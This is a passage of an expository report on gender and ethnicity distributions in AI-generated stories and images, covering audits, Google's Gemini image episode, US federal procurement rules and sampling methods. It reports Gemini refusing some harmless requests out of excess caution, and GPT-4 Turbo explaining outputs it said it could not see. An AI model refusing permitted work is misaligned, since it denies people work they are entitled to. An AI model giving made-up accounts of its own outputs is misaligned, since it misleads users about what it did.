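These results differ greatly from those for realistic job stories, in which Chen and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4o, produced a large surplus of women. The animals are probably not the only reason. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) asked five models for simple children's stories without specifying a job or an animal. They counted gendered words, such as "madame" or "Patrick", and calculated the gap between the male and female shares. GPT-4o's average gap was 0.432, which means that about 72% of the gendered words were male. Three other models had similar gaps, and the smallest model was close to even. Adding a stereotypically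 feminine trait to the prompt reduced GPT-4o's male share to about 61%.

Word counts include minor characters and give more weight to characters mentioned often, so they can't be compared directly with counts of main characters. Still, a model that writes more women than men when the prompt names a job may do the reverse when it doesn't. Other requests can produce a different mix. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), about 29% of the personas that GPT-4o invented from answers to a personality test were non-binary.

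### Leaving gender out

A third policy, besides matching the workforce and balancing the groups, is to leave characters' gender unstated. A model that always does this can't exaggerate a stereotype, and readers can imagine the characters as they like.

*Neutrality Bites* argues that this policy still removes female characters. Nearly all of the animals that did have a gender were male, so a child who read many of these stories would meet male and neutral heroes but almost no heroines. The paper also doesn't consider the neutral animals a gain for non-binary people, since the models almost never used "they" for a single animal. It recommends that models spread genders more equally across characters, with ambiguity as one option among several.

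The study shows that leaving out gender did not produce balance. It is less clear that it made the imbalance worse, because that depends on how many of the animals without a gender would otherwise have been female. Suppose a model would make 75 of 100 animals male and 25 female, roughly the ratio among the people who chose a gender. If it left out the gender of 57 animals at random, about 32 males and 11 females would remain, and the female share would still be 25%. To end up with 41 males and 2 females, the model would have to leave out the gender of 23 of the 25 females but only 34 of the 75 males.

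Some evidence supports such selective avoidance. In the river stories, the models left out the gender of 88.6% of cats, compared with 52.7% in the human survey. They left out the gender of dogs less often than people did (35.9% against 43.3%). But the models that avoided gender most did not consistently have the fewest female animals. OLMo 3 avoided it more than any other model, yet had the highest share of females among the animals it gave a gender.

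Some of the avoidance may simply reflect ordinary English usage, since "it" is a common pronoun for an animal. The researchers speculate that developers use neutrality to counteract known bias, although the researchers chose animal stories partly because they expected developers to have overlooked them. Comparing one model's stories before and after post-training would help settle whether the avoidance comes from developers' choices or ordinary usage.

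Avoiding gender can make writing about human characters less specific. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), ChatGPT gave neutral names such as Alex to characters without gendered pronouns, and its descriptions were noticeably more generic when the prompt specified no gender.

Avoidance also makes the statistics harder to interpret. If a model wrote about one man, one woman and 98 people of no stated gender, women would make up 50% of its gendered characters. Zheng and colleagues therefore report separately how many outputs contained a usable label.

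### The representation ratio

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, analyzed 500,000 very short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. They collected the stories between August and November 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, although a version of the study appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026. The prompts asked for stories about Americans at school, at work, and with partners, friends or siblings. Half of them gave no character power over another, such as a prompt about a doctor working overtime. For these, the researchers calculated a representation ratio:

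representation ratio = group's share of the characters ÷ group's share of the comparison population

A ratio of 1 means the shares are equal, and a ratio of 0.5 means the group's share of characters is half its share of the comparison population. For example, 13.2% of the characters in Claude 2.0's relationship stories were Hispanic, the highest share for any minority ethnic group in any model's stories on one of the three themes. Compared with US workers, who were 20.0% Hispanic in the BLS figures for 2025, the ratio is 0.66 (13.2 ÷ 20.0).

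The same share can give very different ratios in different jobs. If 13.2% of invented characters in each job were Hispanic, the ratio to the real share would be 2.2 for software developers, 6.1% of whom are Hispanic, and 0.27 for housekeepers, 49.8% of whom are. Shieh and colleagues compared even the stories about work with the whole US population, so their ratios measure representation relative to the population rather than the workforce.

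White characters made up 71.0% to 84.1% of the total, depending on the model and theme, with median ratios of about 1.25 to 1.34. The medians for other ethnic groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.66. Women were slightly overrepresented, with a ratio of 1.07, while non-binary people had a ratio of 0.10. The researchers inferred ethnicity from first names using the records of Florida voters, who don't perfectly represent the country.

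### Who helps and who needs help

The other half of the prompts described two characters in unequal roles, such as a star student who mentors a struggling student, or a software developer who mentors a new employee. To see who held which role, Shieh and colleagues calculated a subordination ratio:

subordination ratio = group's share of the subordinate characters ÷ group's share of the dominant characters

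If 30% of the struggling students and 10% of the star students are Hispanic, the ratio is 3. The table shows how often three common names appeared in the school stories, with all five models combined.

| Name | One successful student | Star student who helps | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |

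The stories with two students had more Marias than Johns (13,944 against 8,244), but 97% of the Marias were struggling, compared with 36% of the Johns. Counting names alone could therefore give the misleading impression that adding a second character had made the stories more inclusive. In one of Claude 2.0's stories, John helps Maria with Spanish, although she has recently moved from Mexico and Spanish is her native language.

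The pattern extended beyond one repeated name. The researchers compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and Middle Eastern or North African men and women across the five models and three themes, using names strongly associated with each group. In 104 of the 120 combinations, the group appeared more often in the subordinate role. This was true in only one of the 30 combinations for White men and women. *Who is feared and who is protected?*, an audit of how a model portrays migrants, cites separate research that found subordinate portrayals of nationalities from the Global Majority (roughly, countries outside the West).

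Some of the ratios run into the hundreds or thousands, but these depend on very small counts. *Laissez-Faire Harms*, a shorter account of the study by Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, reports that Claude cast Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. The imbalance is real, but the exact ratio means little, because a second star student named Juan would have halved it to 690.

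In the school theme, women were more often the star student than the struggling one, but in the work theme they more often had the subordinate role. For Asian women, the median subordination ratio was 0.45 at school and 3.75 at work. Averaging the two themes would hide both patterns.

The same problem can arise in any cast with a boss and an assistant. Suppose a model writes 100 office stories, each with one boss and one assistant. If every boss is a man and every assistant is a woman, half of the 200 characters are women, which meets the balance standard even though no woman is in charge.

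Under the workforce standard, each role needs its own base rate. According to BLS figures for 2025, women are 42.9% of lawyers and 86.4% of cleaners. A model that matched both figures in stories about a lawyer and a house cleaner would have a subordination ratio of about 2 for women, if the cleaner counts as the subordinate. Anyone who expects a ratio of 1 therefore wants balance between the roles rather than a match with the workforce. Struggling students and hospital patients have no occupational base rate, so an auditor would need figures for students or patients instead.

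### What is known about role-play

In role-play, a chatbot speaks as a character in a conversation with the user. No published study appears to have counted the gender and ethnicity of the characters that models themselves propose or play. The closest evidence is about characters that users design.

In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,468 descriptions from Character.AI, a site where users write characters for a language model to play. They took 1,468 from among the most popular on the site and chose the other 1,000 at random. Among the descriptions that stated a gender, 87% of the popular ones included a male character and 17% a female one, compared with 79% and 24% of the random ones. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some descriptions cover several characters. Only 16% of the popular descriptions and 10% of the random ones stated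 an ethnicity, most often Japanese.

Most of the popular descriptions (63%) set up an intimate relationship with the user, so the male majority partly reflects whom users want as a romantic partner. Neither the workforce nor the population is an obvious standard of comparison for that. About a quarter of the popular descriptions (26%) involved unequal power, usually with the chatbot's character in the stronger position, as when a famous singer is the boss and the user is his assistant. The study did not examine how the model played these characters.

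Findings from stories are most likely to apply to role-play when the user doesn't specify a minor character's details. If a player walks into a tavern and asks who is behind the bar, the model has to invent someone, much as it would in a story. It could easily default to its usual names, or make the person in charge a man and the person in need of rescue a woman.

The percentages of male and female characters in stories probably don't apply to role-play. The user has often already chosen the main character's gender, and a character who speaks as "I" may never need a gendered pronoun. A model may also vary its characters' genders within a long conversation, which audits of separate stories can't measure.

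The user is also a character in role-play, and a model might choose a rival or a love interest partly because of the user's name. In *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing* (2025), models playing Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles, could infer other players' genders from their first names. However, the study examined how models treated players, not which characters they invented.

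Results from English may not apply to role-play in other languages. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages and found that harmful stereotypes were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region.

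## Google's historical images and US federal rules

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its chatbot Gemini. Users soon found that its pictures of people from history could be badly wrong. Gizmodo (2024) described pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparent refusals to draw white people. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the pictures went viral, and Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22.

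The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), which described two faults. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, but the tuning did not account for requests that clearly should not produce a range. The system had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google switched off only the system's ability to generate pictures of people, and planned extensive testing before restoring it.

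Refusals can distort the overall mix of pictures even if every picture is accurate. Suppose 100 users ask for a white family, 100 for a Black family and 100 for an Asian family. If the system refuses half of the requests for white families, white families make up 20% of the 250 pictures, though a third of the requests were for them.

The pictures came from a separate image model, Imagen 2, so they are not evidence about Gemini's written answers. (The audit by van der Linden and colleagues, in which 78% of invented engineers were women, examined text from a later Gemini model.) The case still matters for text because the first fault could happen there too. Google meant its rule of variety for open requests, but the system applied it to requests where historical facts determined the answer. A chatbot with the same rule could describe a woman commanding a Royal Navy ship in 1805.

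### George Washington, German soldiers and a soldier

Whether variety in gender and ethnicity is an error depends on what the user requested. George Washington was a white man, so a biography that describes him as anything else is wrong.

Historians know that nearly all German soldiers in 1943 were white men. The army enlisted a few thousand Indian volunteers, fewer than one in a thousand of its soldiers, so a single Indian man in German uniform is possible. But if a model invented 100 German soldiers and 25 were Indian, it would misrepresent the army. When a group's makeup is known, as it is here, the workforce standard and historical accuracy require the same proportions.

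"A soldier" is an open role with no stated country or century, so any gender or ethnicity would be acceptable. An auditor applying the workforce standard would first have to choose an army to compare against. The BLS figures would not help even with the American army, because the survey covers only civilians.

The same word can appear in different kinds of request. "The Pope" usually means one living man, "a medieval pope" means a member of a known group, and "a pope" in a novel set in 2200 could be of any gender or ethnicity. If a user has been writing about Stalingrad and then asks for "a soldier", the army and the year are already clear from the conversation. A model therefore has to consider the whole conversation before it applies a rule that calls for variety.

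Raghavan similarly said that people who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may want a range of people, while people who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical or cultural setting, should get what they requested. Football players are a harder example because professional American football players are nearly all men. Raghavan mentioned ethnicity "or any other characteristic" but did not discuss whether the range should include women.

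### How wide a range?

Google's aim rules out always showing the most common gender or ethnicity, but it doesn't specify proportions. It could fit either standard, depending on where the variety has to appear.

Suppose an image generator shows sets of four engineers and draws each engineer independently, with a 15% chance of a woman. All four will be men in 52% of the sets (0.85 to the fourth power). Over thousands of sets, the images meet the workforce standard, yet about half of users see only men. If the developer replaces one man with a woman whenever a set has no women, women's share rises from 15% to about 28% ((0.60 + 0.52) ÷ 4). A developer who wants each user to see a range will therefore show more of the smaller group than its base rate in a lopsided occupation, even without aiming for equal shares.

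OpenAI had earlier published a more specific aim for its image generator DALL·E 2. In July 2022 it announced a technique for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The technique was meant to make pictures "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". This aim is close to the population-share version of the balance standard, with the world in place of a country. OpenAI gave no target, but matching the world's population exactly would make most of the pictured firefighters Asian, because about three fifths of the world's people live in Asia.

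OpenAI reported that users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. That could mean a rise from 1% of users to 12%, or from 8% to 96%, and neither would show how closely the pictures matched the world's population. The technique worked at least partly by modifying prompts that left race or gender open, according to a spokesperson quoted in a New Scientist report that the AI Incident Database reposted. A system like this needs to recognize such prompts reliably, because it will repeat Google's error if it treats "a Viking" like "a firefighter".

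One remedy is to make variety a default that context can override. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, describes defaults of this kind, which it calls guidelines. Users can override them implicitly. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. If a developer treated variety in the same way, mentioning "1943" or "Viking" in a prompt would switch it off.

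### The executive order of July 2025

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the AI models that federal agencies buy. The order opens with a complaint that a major AI model had drawn the Pope, America's founders and Vikings with the wrong race or sex. The description fits Gemini, though the order doesn't name Google. The order attributes the errors to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy.

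Agencies may buy only language models that developers built in accordance with two principles:

- Truth-seeking: models must be truthful when a user wants factual information or analysis. They must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

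If a vendor breaks the resulting contract terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The order does not apply to models sold to the public. It defines a language model as one that produces "natural-language responses", so the principles do not automatically cover image generators, although the order's main example of the problem is pictures.

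When Trump signed the order, he said that "the American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order itself makes the narrower case that the government should not pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. Supporters of either standard could accept that argument when it is applied to the images of Washington or the German soldiers.

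Critics worried more about discrimination. Brookings, a Washington think tank, said the new policy might invite it. President Joe Biden's earlier order had warned that AI could intensify existing inequities and had emphasized protection against unlawful discrimination, and Brookings described Trump's view as the inverse.

### What the order means for an invented engineer

The truth-seeking principle barely applies to open requests such as "Invent an engineer," which have no factual answer. A model can correctly state what share of US engineers are women and still make half of the engineers it invents women.

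The neutrality principle comes closer, because the order's opening section counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI. Quietly tuning a model to make half of its engineers women would probably fit that description. The table applies the wording to five imaginary models. Its readings are inferences from the text, not rulings.

| What the model does | Likely status under the order |
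|---|---|
| Describes George Washington as a woman in answer to a factual question | Violation |
| Invents 50% women engineers because its developer secretly set that target | Probably a violation |
| Invents 50% women engineers under a target its developer has published | Arguably allowed |
| Invents 78% women engineers, though nobody intended it | Probably allowed |
| Invents only male engineers, though nobody intended it | Probably allowed |

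The third row is uncertain because the two halves of the neutrality principle support different answers. Equal shares might count as manipulation in favor of DEI, but the order also lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), specifications or evaluations.

None of the five readings depends on the 15% base rate, so the order does not impose the workforce standard on open requests. It forbids factual errors and discourages hidden tuning toward balance, but it does not address unintended exaggeration of stereotypes, as the last row shows. If a developer noticed that a model made every engineer it invented a man, and raised women's share to 15%, the developer would be deliberately changing "sexual representation". The developer could defend the change as a gain in accuracy, but leaving the model alone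 might seem safer.

Intent is also hard to establish. The audit did not settle whether anyone had deliberately pushed OLMo 3 toward women, even though the model's training data are public. An agency that counted 780 women among 1,000 engineers could not tell from the count whether anyone had intended that result.

### From the order to contracts

The order gave the White House Office of Management and Budget 120 days to issue guidance, which came out on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats both of the order's principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI", and it sets no test for race or sex in a model's answers.

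Most of the guidance concerns paperwork. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, materials for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can also request system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. Agencies should apply the guidance to image generators "where practicable". They had until March 11, 2026 to update their own policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) objected in the online magazine Lawfare that the guidance let vendors evaluate themselves and provided only weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

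The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, then had to turn the principles into contract language. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), restored "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of dogma. It also banned intentional ideological judgments without the order's exception for those that users prompt or can see. A published target of 50% women would have been harder to defend under that draft than under the order.

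Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of a revised draft, and the principles were among the disputed points (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The version that took effect on October 19, 2026 dropped the ban on ideological judgments and most references to the principles. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Formal rulemaking is still to come. GSA planned to add the clause to its standing contracts with vendors from November 6, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

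The government kept the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports reactions from people who had commented on the drafts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the changes and called the original requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the remaining wording to pressure a vendor, though less easily than before.

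McSherry's doubt applies directly to occupational prompts. A user who asks for an engineer and gets one named Maria did not specify a gender, so a man would have been equally unsolicited. Whether either answer is also ideological depends on who is judging.

The Defense Department has kept both principles. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the department told its buyers in a memo of October 20, 2026 that compliance with the order and the guidance is mandatory. The memo includes contract templates that buyers can adapt to each purchase. A company that sells one model to several agencies may therefore have to accept different wording in each contract.

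Under the GSA clause, contractors must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases "output bias". Suppose an update lowers women's share of a model's invented engineers from 78% to 15%. The error falls from 63 points to zero when measured against the workforce standard, but rises from 28 points to 35 when measured against equal shares. The contractor would need to know which standard the agency uses before deciding whether to report the update.

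## Telling a model which distribution to produce

The simplest way to get a model to meet a chosen standard is to put the standard in the prompt, either as a rule ("avoid stereotypes") or as a number ("15% women"). The first tests, which measured the probability of a single word, gave encouraging results, but the results were much worse in later tests that counted answers from separate conversations.

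### "Her", "his" or "their" in 60 occupations

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) gave Anthropic's models sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one in which a nurse tells a patient that "_ shift would be ending in an hour". The sentences covered 60 occupations, and the pronoun always referred to the worker. The models came in eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

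Instead of collecting written answers, the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to "her", "his" and "their". They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the probability of a female pronoun and women's share of the occupation in the BLS figures. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. They compared four prompts:

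- With no special instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every model size.
- A request to avoid bias and gender stereotyping lowered it, but only in models with at least 22 billion parameters.
- When the model also had to write out how it would avoid bias before filling the gap, the correlation fell to nearly 0 in the largest model.
- When the prompt stated the percentage to match, such as a 90% chance of a female pronoun for the nurse, the correlation rose to nearly 1 in the largest model.

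A sentence or two in the prompt was therefore enough to move the largest model's answers toward or away from the actual makeup of the workforce. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that they "do not have a position on which outcome is better", because it depends on the context. The fourth prompt supplied the BLS figure, so it tested whether the model could follow a number rather than whether it knew the workforce's makeup.

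### What a correlation of zero can hide

The correlation was near zero mostly because the largest model favored "their". It gave most of its probability to neutral pronouns and split the rest about evenly between "her" and "his". A model that nearly always wrote "her" would also have a correlation near zero. The table compares rounded BLS figures for 2025 with three imaginary models.

| Percent "her" | BLS figures | Mostly "their" | Nearly always "her" | Too many women |
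|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical engineers | 10 | 5 | 99 | 45 |
| Software developers | 20 | 5 | 99 | 50 |
| Lawyers | 43 | 4 | 98 | 62 |
| Secondary school teachers | 57 | 5 | 99 | 69 |
| Registered nurses | 87 | 5 | 99 | 84 |
| Correlation with BLS figures | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The first two models score the same because the correlation ignores the overall level. If "her" had exactly the same probability in every job, the correlation would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. The last model scores a perfect 1 although it makes 45% of electrical engineers women. Ganguli and colleagues also plotted the probabilities themselves against the BLS figures, which showed that their largest model came close to the stated percentages.

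The paper's own data also include a misleading correlation of about 0. It occurred after longer training, when the largest model reasoned about avoiding bias and gave almost no probability to female pronouns in any occupation.

A follow-up, *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024), used the same kind of sentences but counted only neutral pronouns as fair, so a model that split its answers evenly between "her" and "his" would fail completely. It found that a request to avoid stereotypes worked in models with as few as 3.8 billion parameters. This shows that fairly small models can leave gender out on request, which is a different skill from meeting the workforce standard or producing equal shares.

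### From one word to a thousand chats

When the answer is a single word, a model that gives "her" a 15% probability can produce about 15% women over many separate chats. In a longer answer, the share of women also depends on what the model writes before the gender becomes clear.

When a model invents an engineer, the character's gender usually depends on the name the model chooses, and its probability of "her" in a test sentence doesn't determine how often it will choose "Maria". A model may also reason before it answers. If it concludes in every chat that an engineer is more likely to be a man, it will produce a man every time, even though it had the correct percentage.

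*LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) defined bias as the distance from a chosen target, either an equal split or the BLS figures. It compared the probabilities that models gave to sentences about an occupation with male and with female words. In that test, Llama 3.2 3B was almost exactly even between the genders. In the stories that Chen and colleagues collected, however, the same model's share of men was on average 20 points below the BLS figures, and its ranking of jobs by gender was close to the real one. The sentence test may make models look more even than they are, because changing one word only slightly alters the probability of a whole sentence.

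Shrestha and Srinivasan then fine-tuned two Llama models toward the BLS figures. This cut the models' distance from those figures by 54% and 57% on occupations left out of the training. They measured this in sentence probabilities too, so it is unknown whether the models' stories would have changed as much.

Ganguli and colleagues had already found that longer training with human feedback, a form of post-training, tended to push all of the probability onto either the female or the male pronoun. They got the best match with the stated percentages after only 50 training steps, and a worse match after 300. They attributed this to the tendency of such training to make a model's outputs less varied.

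### Asking for 49%

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and sent each request 100 separate times. When they asked for "1" 45% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it twice in 100 answers. All eight models they tested hardly ever answered "1" when the stated probability was just below 50%, and nearly always did when it was just above. Setting Gemini's temperature to the maximum made almost no difference.

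If a model treated gender in the same way, an instruction to match the workforce would make every lawyer a man and every secondary school teacher a woman. The instruction would exaggerate stereotypes, which its author wanted to prevent. Asking for exactly 50% is not a reliable fix, because the model's preference for one of the words can then decide the answer. For example, Gemini chose "sun" over "moon" about 98% of the time when given equal odds.

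The models could often work out the right strategy. In a problem about matching genetic data, all five models tested reasoned that they should answer "A" 40% of the time, but they almost never answered "A". In a similar example from *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), Llama 3.1 had to produce a 1 with a probability of 75%. In one reply, it assigned the numbers from 0 to 0.75 to "1" and the rest to "0". This method is correct, but it needs a random number to start from.

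Even simple random choices are difficult for these models. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked to flip a coin answered "heads" 85% of the time. Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of answers. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found clear failures even with reasoning switched off, so written reasoning is not the only cause. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) names post-training as a key cause and cites research in which base models were better at generating random numbers.

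### Stated percentages for people

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested whether models follow stated percentages when describing people. They asked each of six models 1,000 separate times for a description of a person in a coat, to use as a prompt for an image generator. Each request gave target percentages for gender and ethnicity from US census data.

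| Percent | Women | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated target | 50.5 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 12.6 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 25.0 | 41.8 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 33.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.6 | 54.5 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.7 | 57.2 | 27.1 | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3 | 70.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 17.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.2 | 51.3 | 42.9 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.7 | 45.0 | 10.3 | 15.6 | 29.1 |

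All of the models missed the targets by more than chance would explain, but they did not simply give the most common answer every time. For ethnicity, that would have meant describing only White people. Qwen3-32B came fairly close to the ethnic targets but missed the gender target by 20 points. The models also erred in different directions, so a correction that suited GPT-4o would make Llama 4 Scout worse.

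Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, tested prompts that stated percentages for 39 British and American occupations, whereas the coat prompt named no job. They collected 100 separate answers for each occupation and used four small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they asked directly for a worker's gender, the share of women in US jobs was off by an average of 13 points for both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Stating the correct percentages raised the error to 23 points for both models, but hardly changed it for the two smaller ones.

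For stories about US workers, stating the percentages left the error at 26 points for Qwen2.5 7B and raised it by about 7 points for the other three models. A vaguer instruction to follow real-world statistics produced larger errors for all four, from 28 to 45 points.

Jiang and colleagues then trained the models to start each answer with a marker for the worker's gender and to write text that matched it. The training adjusted the marker's probability to match the target. This cut the error for US jobs to between 7 and 16 points when the request asked for gender directly, but it did not help with stories, where the errors remained between 25 and 28 points. For comparison, they also tested preference optimization. When the target was an equal split, all four models ended up giving only one gender for each job, although half of the preferred training answers were about women and half about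 men.

### Twelve women and twelve men

Models match a requested distribution more closely when they give many answers in one reply. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers at once, with a 49% chance of "1", the first was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on an outcome with a stated probability of 70%. Every model came within 16 percentage points of 70% when it gave 1,000 answers in one reply, but most were off by about 30 points in separate requests, as they would be if they always chose the likelier outcome.

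Within one reply, a model can compensate for its earlier answers, for example by adding more women after listing six men and two women. In separate chats, it has no record of its other answers, so to produce the right mix it has to give each option the right probability when the software draws the word.

In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, researchers asked each model for 24 stories in a single reply about professionals in one of 25 occupational groups. They then told the model what mix of genders and ethnicities it had produced and asked it to explain why. They included the explanation in a new prompt asking for 24 more stories with an equal mix. They also tried a simpler prompt that requested balance but didn't include an explanation. The table shows how many of the 25 groups had exactly 12 women and 12 men.

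| Model | No request for balance | Request for balance | Request with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 11 | 8 |

Asking for explanations worked better than the simpler request only for Claude. Even for Claude, the explanations may not have caused the difference, because the longer prompt also asked for balanced genders within each ethnic group. The explanations are also weak evidence about causes. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo said it could not see the responses in question but still offered some general reasons.

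Independent random choices would give an exact split in only about 4 of the 25 groups. All nine results are higher, so the models probably evened out the genders within a batch without being asked to. Qwen2.5-Max, one of the newer models tested, planned this in its written reasoning, which included the idea of alternating between male and female.

The gaps between ethnic groups were larger than the gap between the genders. The target was 25% each for people of European, African, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander descent. All three models produced too many characters in the last group and too few of African and Hispanic descent. The researchers measured the total gap as the share of characters who would have to change groups to reach the target. For GPT-4 Turbo, it fell only from 23.5% to 20.3%, which still left about five characters in the wrong group in each batch of 24.

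Part of the Asian surplus may come from how the models varied their characters, since a list with many nationalities can still be uneven by ethnic group. Qwen2.5-Max's plan gave each of 24 artists and designers a different nationality. The researchers counted 38% of its characters as Asian or Pacific Islander, a group that included people from the Middle East.

The explanations helped more with combinations of gender and ethnicity. Each of the eight combinations had a target of 12.5%, or three characters per batch. With the simpler request, Claude's most common combination had 1.8 times its target share and its least common had 0.5 times. With explanations, the figures were 1.3 and 0.7. GPT-4 Turbo improved much less. Its figure for the most common combination fell from 2.0 to 1.8, and its figure for the least common barely changed.

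Asking for stories in batches also makes them shorter. A request for one story often produced more than 800 words, while the stories in a batch of 24 were usually one to three sentences long. Someone who wants a single long story about a nurse can't get it by asking for a batch.

### Drawing the gender outside the model

One partial solution is to have the model write a random string of characters first and base its choice on the string, as *String Seed of Thought* (2025) proposes. The version in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) uses exactly 16 characters. A model could, for example, turn the characters into numbers, add them up and take the last two digits of the sum. If the target is 15% women, it would choose a woman when those digits are between 00 and 14. The method works only if the strings vary enough and the model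 does the arithmetic correctly.

Supplying the randomness from outside the model is safer. *UnpredictaBench* reports that leading models are bad at sampling directly from a target distribution but can turn a random seed into samples from it. Yang and Zhang reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 matched the target distribution when users asked them to choose by running code, but published no figures for this.

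The simplest method is to make the random choice outside the model. Before each chat, an ordinary program picks a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.15, the program adds "a woman" to the request for an engineer, and otherwise it adds "a man". This works without any record of other chats because the variation comes from the program. For equal shares, the developer changes 0.15 to 0.5.

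The model then only has to follow the instruction, which is much easier than matching a percentage. When the OLMo 3 researchers stated a worker's gender in the prompt, about nine in ten narratives matched it, according to their classifier. As with variety in image generators, the program should add a gender only when the request leaves it open. Adding a gender also can't prevent stereotyped descriptions, since Mickel and colleagues found different typical words for women and men even when the prompt stated the gender.

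The BLS table of occupations lists gender and ethnicity separately, so drawing both jointly for an invented person takes more data than the table provides. In 2025, 86.4% of maids and housekeeping cleaners were women and 49.8% were Hispanic. Drawing gender and ethnicity independently would make 43% of the invented cleaners Hispanic women, but the real share could be anywhere from 36.2% to 49.8%.

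## Which standard suits which request

A developer can meet any gender target by randomly choosing each person's gender outside the model, so the remaining problem is choosing the target. Earlier audits offer little guidance because researchers compared models' answers with very different standards.

### Eight cases compared

The table lists one main example for each kind of request, with the models and the year of the publication or event.

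| Request | Base rate | Answers compared with the base rate | Researchers' reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles of workers in 41 US jobs (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral-medium; van der Linden and colleagues, 2026) | BLS figures | More Hispanic and Asian workers, fewer White and Black ones; usually one gender per job | BLS figures, as a description |
| Stories about workers in 106 jobs (ten models; Chen and colleagues, 2025) | BLS figures | More women, with jobs in roughly their real order | BLS figures and stereotype ratings |
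| Narratives about workers in 15 jobs (OLMo 3 7B; Gadhia and colleagues, 2026) | BLS figures | More women, except in the most male jobs | BLS figures and the base model |
| One name from a list of eight (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 3 70B; Nghiem and colleagues, 2024) | BLS figures for 30 of 40 jobs | More women in most jobs | Equal chances and BLS figures |
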